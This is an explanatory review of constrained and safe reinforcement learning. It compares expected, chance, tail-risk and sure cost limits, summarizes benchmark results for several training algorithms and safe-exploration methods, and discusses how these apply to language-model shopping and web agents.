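Chance limits can also require randomness. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, some optimal policy chooses between two actions in each state by tossing a weighted coin. They find that a policy without randomness is good enough when the permitted risk is zero. McMahan and Zhu reach the same conclusion for limits that must always hold. If a random policy always stays within the budget, every action it might take is acceptable.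 The designer can therefore replace each random draw with whichever of those actions leads to the highest expected reward and still stay within the budget.

A sure limit therefore depends only on a policy's support, the set of actions it gives a probability above zero. Lowering the temperature to a value above zero leaves the support unchanged, so it cannot help an agent meet a sure limit, though it may help with any of the other three.

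### How small chances add up

A limit means little until the designer has said what it covers: a step, an episode, or everything a fleet of agents does in a year. If each of n steps has the same chance p of causing harm, whatever happened before, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of steps | p = 0.1% | p = 0.001% |
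|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

An agent that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step is more likely than not to cause harm in a task of 1,000 steps. To limit the chance of harm over the whole task to 1%, it would have to cause harm in only about one step in 100,000.

The same formula applies to repeated episodes and to fleets. If a household uses a shopping agent once a week and each use has a 1% chance of a bad episode, the most the limit allows, the household has a 41% chance of at least one bad episode within a year. A company that runs the agent once for each of 1,000 households should expect about ten bad episodes and has less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding them all. The household and the company may reasonably disagree about whether the limit is strict enough.

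The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet that runs on one model. If a popular shop changes its checkout page, hundreds of agents may misread the same button on the same day. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, but the chance that ten or more fail is only about one in nine million. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure drops to 0.1%, but every failure affects all 1,000 customers. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a limit on expected cost would not distinguish between the two fleets. A company could make the difference visible by limiting the fleet's total cost per day, and could reduce the damage by staggering software updates so that a new fault reaches a few agents first.

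### What a cost number misses

All four limits depend on what people choose to count as a cost. The running robots incur a cost of 1 for each step above the speed threshold, no matter how far they exceed it. That is good enough for a simulated race, but on a street with pedestrians, a robot could stay within a limit on this cost and still reach a fatal speed.

Adding up costs also treats harms as interchangeable, so four 25-euro mistakes count the same as one 100-euro mistake. This is sensible for money a shop will refund, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a family photograph, being careful in later episodes won't bring it back. Wachi and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume an agent can get from any state to any other, an assumption that fails when the agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. A designer can give irreversible acts a very high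 cost, but under an expected-cost limit this only makes them rarer. At a cost of a million and a budget of 25, the limit still allows one such act in 40,000 episodes.

The people harmed may also have no say in how the cost is defined. For example, an agent might book tables at five restaurants so that its user can decide later, then cancel four of them an hour before dinner. If the bookings are free, the user's cost is zero and the agent has met even a limit on every case, but four restaurants have each lost an evening's income from a table. Averaging makes this worse, because the average can be low when a few strangers are badly harmed and no one else is harmed.

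A sure limit holds in every episode, but it covers only the harms that the designer thought to count. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer assigns a cost to every action in every state, and in practice anything not on the list of harms gets a cost of zero. On the live web, no designer can complete that list. For example, a shopping agent might accept a free trial to get a discount, and its recorded cost would be zero even if the subscription started charging the user a month after the episode ended.

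### The case for sure limits on irreversible acts

The strongest reason to put a sure limit on an irreversible act is that the person harmed experiences one outcome, not an average of many. McMahan and Zhu say of a vehicle on a long route that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Likewise, a user whose agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person is not helped by the thousands of files that other agents sent correctly. When mistakes are reversible, a company can compensate the few people harmed out of what everyone else saves, which makes a limit on the average easier to defend. Repetition strengthens the case for a sure limit, because if each independent episode carries the same nonzero chance of an irreversible act, the chance of at least one approaches certainty as episodes accumulate, and each does permanent damage.

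McMahan and Zhu also show that a designer cannot reliably enforce a sure limit by imposing a weaker one. Policies that are optimal under expected-cost or chance limits can exceed a sure limit by any amount. Shrinking the budget until no violations remain can sacrifice almost all of the reward. In the single-choice example, a limit on average cost guarantees that no episode exceeds 25 only if the designer sets that limit to zero.

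Guaranteeing a limit in every case requires a different method. The agent keeps a running total of its costs, and before each step it considers only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget. With 10 of its 25 units left, it may take an action that costs at most 10, but not one that costs 2 on average and occasionally 50. If the agent can always do nothing at no cost, it will always have an acceptable action. Otherwise it could get stuck, for example by using its last unit to reach a situation where every option costs something.

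The main objection to requiring knowledge of the worst case is that an agent in an open environment can rarely be certain how much harm an action will do. A search may reveal private information, and a message to the user may reach someone else. If the agent may act only where no harm is possible, it may have to do nothing at all. Mathematical results also support the objection. Shen and colleagues note that when the disturbances acting on a system have no upper bound, no policy can maintain even a stated probability of safety forever. Their guarantee covers a limited number of future steps. McMahan and Zhu's procedure can end by reporting that no acceptable policy exists.

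Engineers avoid this problem by choosing carefully what the sure limit applies to. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits that must hold at every moment, including limits on the torque of a robot's motors and the dose of a drug. A controller sets these quantities itself, so it can keep them within their limits whatever else happens. The survey describes limits on the probability of a crash for spacecraft landings, where the outcome also depends on conditions that the controller does not set.

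An agent on the web can follow the same pattern. No designer can guarantee that it will never misread a checkout page. But if it can pay only with a prepaid card that holds 25 euros and cannot go into debt, the worst possible loss from its spending is 25 euros, however badly it misreads the page. It can still browse, search and fill carts. This answers much of the objection where money is concerned, but the card does not prevent the agent from sending a message to the wrong person. To prevent that, the designer would have to restrict the messages the agent can send, with a list of allowed actions or a person's confirmation, and accept that it will sometimes fail to send a useful one.

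## Whether constrained reinforcement learning controls the worst episodes

Constrained reinforcement learning trains the agent on cost as well as reward. This builds the limit into the policy, whereas a prepaid card limits spending from outside the agent. The main methods differ in how they use cost in training and in which of the four limits they target.

### How the training methods work

The most common method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty as training goes on. The penalty's weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. First the policy changes so as to increase

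J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and d the budget. Then the software measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is a step size. The multiplier grows while the average cost is over budget and shrinks toward zero while it is under.

In the single-choice example, the risky action has reward 10 and cost 100, and the budget is 25. The agent prefers the risky action whenever λ is below 0.1. Suppose λ starts at 0.095, η is 0.0004 and the agent adapts fully after each update. It takes the risky action, which puts it 75 over budget, and λ rises to 0.125. It then acts safely for three rounds while λ falls by 0.01 each time, back to 0.095, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over training is exactly 25, but the finished policy either always takes the risky action or never does, depending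 on when training stops.

Real policies change more gradually, but they can show the same lag. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that the multiplier reacts only after a violation and can then overshoot. Their penalty starts before the expected cost reaches the budget and steepens as it gets closer. With the steepness setting at 10, the penalty's slope is 0.01 when the expected cost is 10 units below budget, 0.1 at 1 unit below and 1 at 0.1 units below. This may prevent many violations, but it still limits only the average cost across episodes.

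*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, checks the budget at each update. From the current policy's episodes, the software predicts what a slightly different policy would cost, using

predicted cost = current cost + (average extra cost per step) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget and whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. With γ at 0.99, a current cost of 20 and a budget of 25, the new policy may add at most 0.05 per step. The policies have to stay close because the data come from the old one and say little about a very different one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), methods with a multiplier kept to their cost limits more consistently than CPO in an earlier set of simulated tasks, and neither approach guarantees that any single episode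 is safe.

To focus on the worst outcomes, a designer can change the critic, the network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. An ordinary critic predicts the average cost, while a distributional critic predicts a range of quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. To teach the critic that quantile, training penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The software then averages the highest quantiles to estimate CVaR and multiplies the estimate by λ. If one action always costs 10, and another costs nothing 90% of the time and 100 otherwise, an ordinary critic predicts 10 for both. A critic for the worst tenth of outcomes predicts 10 for the first action and 100 for the second.

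The estimate depends on the shape the critic assumes for the cost distribution. One version of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) assumes a normal distribution, for which the average of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For the second action, this gives about 63 instead of 100. Even an accurate critic estimates only the costs still to come from the present state, whereas a CVaR limit on episodes is based on each episode's total cost.

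Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. As Tetteh and Fleming describe it, the balance z starts at 1 and each step's cost reduces it:

z ← z − c/d.

An agent with a budget of 25 violations can observe the fraction it has left, which is 0.6 after ten violations, and become more careful. Once the balance is negative, a penalty replaces the normal reward. The aim is to keep every episode within the budget, but the penalty discourages exceeding it without making that impossible. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra points but has a 1% chance of pushing the agent over budget, which would lose it 500 points in total. The expected loss is 5 points, less than the gain, so an agent that maximizes expected reward should take the shortcut.

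| Method | What training penalizes | Limit it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Average cost above the budget | Expected cost |
| CPO | Nothing directly; it rejects updates with too high a predicted cost | Expected cost |
| Distributional critic | High estimated cost in the worst outcomes | CVaR |
| Remaining budget as state | Every step after the budget runs out | Sure |

Limits on the chance of exceeding a budget are harder to train for, because each episode either exceeds the budget or does not, which gives no obvious signal of whether a small change in the policy helped. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) derives a formula for the direction in which to change a policy to make it more likely to stay in a safe set throughout an episode.

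### The worst tenth under five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms to see how far training on average cost protects against the worst episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to three popular training methods, while CPO and FOCOPS constrain each policy update. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal or press the right button while avoiding hazards. Each violation at a step added 1 to the cost, and the budget was 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

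| Task | Algorithm | Average of worst tenth | Multiple of budget | Average cost | Reward | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
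| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

No combination came close to being safe in its worst episodes. Eight of the nine also missed the easier target they were trained for, which was to stay within the budget on average. Only CPO met that target, but its ten worst episodes caused almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other 90 averaged about 6. It also earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best algorithms, so it was barely doing the task.

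When costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average up to ten times the overall mean, so a mean cost of 19 allows the worst tenth to average 190. To guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25 by limiting only the mean, a designer would have to keep the mean at or below 2.5.

Each trained policy gives a distribution over movements, but the test software made the robots' actions deterministic by always taking the mean instead of sampling. This is roughly equivalent to temperature zero. The bad tails remained because the layouts still varied and the policies handled some of them badly, so removing random action selection did not make these agents safe. The tests do not show whether sampling would have made the tails worse.

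### Stricter training in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stricter families of constraint. The first added the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. The second used a critic with 32 cost quantiles. In the third, the multiplier responded to the worst of the ten latest training episodes, or to their average plus a margin for spread, instead of the plain average. The fourth, feasibility gating, trained a critic to predict whether the agent could still avoid a violation. The agent pursued reward only where the critic predicted that it could, and elsewhere minimized the predicted violation.

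All four methods failed to control the worst episodes. In 38 training runs, stronger penalties drove reward toward zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming fully measured 17 policies for PointGoal1, including one trained without constraints, and none was safe in its worst episodes. On PointButton1, the cost of the worst tenth was 8 to 17 times the budget. Feasibility gating and the remaining-budget method were tested only on PointGoal1, so the evidence that they fail comes from a single task.

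Giving up reward did not make the robot safer, because a robot can fail at its task and still spend hundreds of steps violating the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard for any penalty to discourage the harm without also discouraging the task.

Results were much better on the locomotion tasks, which involve running with a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favors uncertain actions. Its worst tenth of episodes stayed within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth task, it did so in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC each kept the worst tenth within budget on two tasks, but on one of WCSAC's two, its reward was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

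Penalizing the tail directly was unnecessary on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming checked, because a version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the average cost was also safe in every run. Ordinary multipliers worked in some cases when trained to a lower budget than the real one. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth cost of zero on the HalfCheetah task, but it earned 1,693 compared with OQ-SAC's 2,868. These lower-budget results come from one training run per setting.

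### When the tail is controllable

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and it earned high rewards in both. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. In PointButton1, some safe episodes earned high rewards, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

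By definition, a safe tail requires at least 91 safe episodes out of 100, because if ten or more exceed the budget, the ten worst must average more than the budget. In the experiments, training found policies with a safe tail and good rewards in locomotion but not in navigation. Even 91 safe episodes may not be enough. In one version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were safe, but the worst tenth still averaged 116 and the agent earned no reward.

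Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards while keeping everything else the same. With one, four and eight hazards, reward stayed near 27 while the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, reward fell to 6.8 and the worst tenth reached 397. No setting was safe. These results fit their explanation, but each setting had only one training run, and the two-hazard result breaks the pattern.

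The comparison between task types is also hard to interpret, because the worst episodes were controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, and any difference between the two types could be the cause. For example, a running robot largely sets its own speed and can slow down, whereas a navigating robot faces hazards placed by someone else. Limiting the running robot's speed is therefore like limiting a motor's torque, while limiting the navigating robot's encounters with hazards is more like limiting crashes. Most results also rest on only three training runs, and each estimate of the worst tenth rests on ten episodes.

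### Methods that report better tails

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some agents trained to avoid the worst outcomes fail because they learn too cautiously. In their maze, a short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, a long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so it meets a limit on expected cost but not one on cost in the worst twentieth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, took the short path in every training run. WCSAC, which limits cost in the worst episodes, learned to take the long path in only 60% of runs, and otherwise got stuck and took neither. When the chance of a guard was 10%, it learned to take the long path in 30% of runs.

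ORAC trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While exploring, the agent favors actions whose reward might be high and whose worst-case cost might be low. ORAC found the long path in all runs at the 15% setting and in 80% of runs at the 10% setting. The agent uses this optimism only to collect experience, but it can lead to constraint violations during training.

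ORAC also did well on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with episodes of 400 steps and a cost budget of 10. On PointGoal1, when trained to limit the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, it held that cost to 10.0, against 31.0 for SAC-Lagrangian, and gave up only about 7% of the reward. On PointButton1, the worst quarter averaged 12.7, slightly over budget.

This looks very different from Tetteh and Fleming's results on the same two tasks. The worst quarter of episodes is an easier test than the worst tenth, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If the worst quarter averages 10, which is the budget, the worst tenth can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget, while Tetteh and Fleming found at least 4.4 times. The budgets were equally strict, since both allow violations in 2.5% of steps. But McCarthy and colleagues trained for five times as long and made each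 simulated step longer to speed up learning. Either change could matter, so the navigation failures may not be inherent to those tasks. WCSAC did almost as well as ORAC on the modified PointGoal1, which also suggests that the setup made much of the difference.

Controlling the tail reduced reward more in a simulation of a building's heating with random power cuts. ORAC kept the average cost of the worst twentieth of episodes to 703, within the budget of 720, while SAC-Lagrangian reached 861. But ORAC's reward was −1,299, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian. Rewards are negative because they reflect the building's demand on the grid. The agent cannot prevent power cuts, so it has to store energy in case one happens, although usually none does.

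In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) improve safety in small steps instead of forcing each new policy to meet the constraints at once. They first compute a target policy closer to meeting the constraints, then train a neural network to imitate it. They prove that such a process converges to the safe set, and report results that match or beat those of carefully tuned alternatives. But convergence protects the worst episodes only if the constraints cover them.

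Another approach is to plan before each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, penalize an action when its estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget. They prove that if the estimate is within budget and the search has visited each point in the tree often enough, the true CVaR exceeds the budget by at most a chosen margin, with a chosen probability. For the worst tenth of outcomes, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 148,000 visits to each point. A fast simulator might manage that, but an agent can't place that many trial orders with a real shop.

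In a highway driving simulation, the constrained method reduced the CVaR of cost from 0.70 under ordinary tree search to 0.30, and a version that allows for errors in the simulated model reduced it to 0.24. Both versions also earned more reward than ordinary search. The cost budget was 4 per episode. If the reported figures are episode totals, as the paper labels them, ordinary search was already well within that budget, so the experiment shows safer driving but does not test whether the limit holds when it conflicts with the task.

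### From simulated robots to language-model agents

Developers have begun to train language models with the same multipliers. Many use GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies two ways in which simply adding a multiplier to GRPO fails. One is that the model that scores harm may be biased. If it misses half of all harmful answers, a true rate of 10% is measured as 5%, and the multiplier stops growing too early.

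The other problem arises because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward and differ only in cost, the division cancels the cost multiplier, so a multiplier of 10 gives exactly the same training signal as a multiplier of 0.1. Keeping the multiplier out of that division fixes this. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots from images and instructions, similarly standardizes reward and cost separately before combining them. With both problems fixed, the vision-language models in *Safety as a Budget* gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time on new prompts, down from 8.9% under standard GRPO.

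Results for agents that take several steps are less encouraging. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests agents on the decisions of a general practitioner, such as whether to refer a patient to a specialist. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with constrained GRPO missed 82.1% of required referrals, compared with 83.6% under ordinary GRPO. The researchers capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, so the penalty could not grow beyond that point however often the agent missed a referral.

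*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies a multiplier to agents that can offer customers compensation. The multiplier holds the average cost to a budget by responding to both the latest overspending and the accumulated total. This suits a company that cares about its total bill, but it does not cap any single payment. For agents that browse websites, *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines limits on requests, delay and failures, and points out that most earlier methods limit a single quantity and assume short tasks.

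Some researchers have trained language models under stricter limits than one on average cost, though so far only on single answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, found that 97% of a small model's answers were safe when training emphasized the answers with the highest costs, against 93% with a limit on average cost. The average cost got slightly worse and the answers became less helpful. The same model judged safety and supplied the costs in training. When a separate judge compared the two versions on a different set of harmful requests, it rated the version that emphasized high-cost answers less harmful in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied.

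In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained models with a chance limit, which allows at most 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than a set amount. They tested it by training models on data that was half harmful. A Llama model trained with the limit gave harmful answers to 78% of dangerous prompts, compared with 91% without the limit. The model had started at 79%, so the limit only preserved its existing poor level of safety.

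A shopping agent's costs resemble those in both kinds of robot task. A listed price is like a running robot's speed, since the agent can check it before acting. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies agents that pay posted prices to use tools under a hard budget. In that setting, ordinary software can block any call that costs more than the remaining balance. A free trial that turns into a subscription is more like a hazard in a new layout. Training can teach an agent to avoid the traps it has met, and asking the user before ordering is safe and useful in most episodes. But a trap that never produced a cost in training adds nothing to the multiplier, the critic's predictions or the running balance.

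## Exploring without irreversible harm

Most of the training methods described so far learn about a harm by causing it. A simulated robot can run into hazards thousands of times without hurting anyone while its estimates of harm improve, but an agent that learns on a real website or in a real car causes real harm during training. Safe exploration means keeping within the limits on harm during training as well as afterward.

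*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) defines a learning algorithm as exploring safely if the policy it produces after each update satisfies every constraint. Many earlier methods only keep the average violation across all the policies small or at zero, so one policy can overspend by 50 euros if another underspends by 50. Even the stricter definition uses limits on expected cost, so a policy with rare, very costly episodes can still count as safe.

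### Walking along a cliff

The best-known example of harm during learning is the cliff walk in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the edge of the grid between them. According to UBC's lecture slides *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), the agent loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs right beside the cliff.

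Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, learn different paths. Both estimate a value Q for each move in each square, and both explore with the epsilon-greedy rule. After a move that brings reward r and leads to square s′, each shifts its estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best next move

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next move the agent actually makes

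Suppose the best move from a square beside the cliff is worth −10, two others are worth −12, and stepping off the cliff is worth −110. Q-learning values the square at −10. If the agent chooses its move at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), Sarsa values the square at −12.6 on average, because it includes the 2.5% chance of stepping off. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Q-learning therefore finds the shortest path but keeps falling while it learns, and Sarsa settles on a safer path further from the edge. Simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) show the same difference with ε at 0.3.

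The better path depends on how randomly the agent acts. If the cliff is ten squares long and ε is 0.1, an agent walking along the edge falls on about 22% of its walks and loses an average of about 22 points per walk to falls. A path one row further back takes two extra moves, but the agent falls on fewer than 1% of walks because falling now takes two wrong moves in a row. When ε is below about 0.008, the agent loses fewer points to falls from the edge than it would to the two extra moves, so the short path is better. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) notes that both algorithms can reach the shortest path if the designer reduces ε.

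A shopping agent faces a similar choice when it prepares an order for the user to review. If it stops on the final checkout page, one stray click buys the groceries. If it stops at the cart, buying them takes two stray clicks. With a 2% chance of a stray click at each step, the risk of an accidental purchase is 2% at checkout and 0.04% at the cart. Developers often train Q-learning agents with random exploration and then switch it off, so a route right next to a hazard can be reasonable for those agents. The same route would be dangerous for a language-model agent whose provider fixes the temperature at 1, because its actions remain random.

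Sarsa does not explore safely either. It learns to avoid the edge only by falling off it, and it can keep learning after a fall because the game puts it back at the start each time.

### States the agent can return from

An agent can learn which states are safe without entering unsafe ones if it starts with a small set of states that its designer has checked and expands the set step by step. For example, suppose a robot on a hillside tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. It measures a slope of 15 degrees where it stands, and its designer knows the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per meter. The slope is therefore at most 30 degrees anywhere within 3 meters, so the robot can safely move within that area, take new measurements and add more ground to the set.

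The robot could get stuck in a state that is itself safe. For example, a shallow pit of loose sand would pass the slope test, but the robot might be unable to climb out. The algorithm should add a state only if the robot can reach it through safe states and get back. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists several methods of this kind. Some allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state, and others allow only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those already observed.

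These methods need a safe place to start, a known limit on how quickly danger can increase between neighboring states, and a model good enough to predict whether the agent can return. If the hillside has a sudden drop, the 5-degree rule is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. The robot will also never discover good ground beyond a steep strip it cannot safely cross.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that many of these methods first explore only to enlarge the safe set, and may perform the actual task arbitrarily badly in the meantime. They add that the methods need a great deal of computation when many numbers describe each state. A method by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) also requires someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

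### Starting from a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues propose, starts with a policy that is already safe but not very good, such as one trained in a simulator or on old recordings. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the safe policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and 10 already used, and ignoring discounting, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimated future cost of 12 but not one with an estimate of 18.

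SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by training several neural networks to predict what will happen next and adding a penalty where their predictions differ. As the agent gathers data, the differences shrink and the cautious policy takes over less often. The agent does its risky trial and error inside these learned models. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned, so it learns to look for routes that earn more without triggering a takeover.

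Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The assumptions are demanding. The cautious policy must be safe in every environment the designer considers plausible, and the real environment must be one of them. The cautious policy must also cost no more than the best policy from any state. The proof also requires known limits on how strongly small changes in a state or action can affect the result.

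SOOPER also kept within its safety limits in experiments where the designers could not verify these assumptions. In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout learning in all five, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did. On PointGoal1, one of the navigation tasks in which Tetteh and Fleming found such high-cost worst episodes, it started from 2 million recorded steps and again improved while staying within the limit. A real remote-controlled race car learned to reach a goal behind three tires, and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five training runs without exceeding its cost limit.

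These results concern average cost, usually taken over 128 episodes at a time in the simulations, so they do not show whether the worst tenth of episodes was safe. The method also requires returning the agent to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

### Staying within the limit at every update

Ni and Kamgarpour also begin with a safe policy but do not keep it as a backup. They build the limits into the score that training maximizes:

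score = V₀ + η Σ log Vᵢ

Here V₀ is the expected reward, Vᵢ is the margin left before limit i, and η is a small weight. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin shrinks to zero, so when a policy is close to a limit, moving away improves the objective more than earning extra reward does. The preemptive penalty described earlier has a similar shape, but this method adds a proof that training does not accidentally cross the limit.

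The algorithm has to estimate each margin from sample episodes, and if it overestimates one, the next update may break the limit. It therefore takes smaller steps near the limit and needs more episodes before each one. In the analysis, the number of episodes grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin requires 16 times as many. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the remaining gap to the best policy takes 64 times as much data. That takes 16 times as much with a leading method that lets one policy's violations be offset by another's slack.

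The guarantee holds with high probability and requires a starting policy with some safety margin. The proof that the algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy also requires the policies to stay random enough to keep exploring. Softmax policies no longer meet this requirement as they approach always choosing the same action, for example at a very low temperature, so a designer who uses them has to stop them from getting that far.

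In a gridworld test, the algorithm Ni and Kamgarpour chose kept every policy within the limits and set the size of its updates automatically from its samples. Two other algorithms also stayed within the limits, but only after the researchers tuned the update size by hand. Automatic sizing is a bigger advantage on a live system than in a gridworld, since tuning by hand could mean trying update sizes that break the limits.

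### Learning only from safe data

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, want a stricter rule, under which the agent never visits an unsafe state during training. A separate behavior policy collects all the data. It does not have to be good at the task, but it has to stay within the safe states and act randomly enough to try different things there. The algorithm then learns values from this data and weights the usual softmax formula by the behavior policy:

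P(a) ∝ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here π_b(a) is the behavior policy's probability for action a, and λ acts as the temperature. An action the behavior policy never takes would get zero probability, but the mathematics requires positive probabilities, so the algorithm first mixes in a small uniform probability η for all actions.

The uniform part can make the agent take actions that its behavior policy never takes. Suppose the grocery agent's behavior policy asks half the time, fills the cart half the time and never buys. Setting η to 0.01 gives buying a weight of 0.33%. Buying also keeps its starting value of 0, because the agent has never tried it. If asking has a value of 5 and filling the cart has a value of 3, the learned policy buys 0.004% of the time at λ = 1. But if the agent loses points at every step, the values might be −5 for asking and −7 for filling the cart. The untested 0 for buying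 is then the highest value, and the agent buys 47% of the time. A designer can prevent this by leaving η out of the final formula, which makes the chance of buying exactly zero.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a grid of 16 squares without falling through holes in the ice. The new method and ordinary Q-learning both outperformed the behavior policy that supplied their data, and the new method learned faster and more steadily. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the new method at the highest score kept the pole closer to upright than the alternatives did. Neither task has negative rewards in its standard form, so the problem with untested actions would not have shown up.

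Lim and colleagues assume that the behavior policy is safe. They call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and accept a small chance of unsafe states in practice. When they estimated the behavior policy from a dataset in the continuous version of CartPole, the estimate was poor and the learned policy became too cautious to do well. A web developer who trained an agent on records of careful shoppers could expect similar trouble, because the records would contain few of the pages where the shoppers turned back and nothing about what would have happened if they had continued.

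### Why complete exploration meets every trap

All of these designs rely on something safe that the designer supplies in advance. Cohen and colleagues show why an agent cannot just keep exploring until it has learned everything itself.

The agent has one endless life with no resets, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its environment can be any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Future rewards are discounted and scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. This standard is modest in one respect, because an agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

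The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's expected future reward does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause or encounter the event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. An event stays accessible if, on infinitely many recognizable occasions, following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would bring it about with at least some fixed positive probability.

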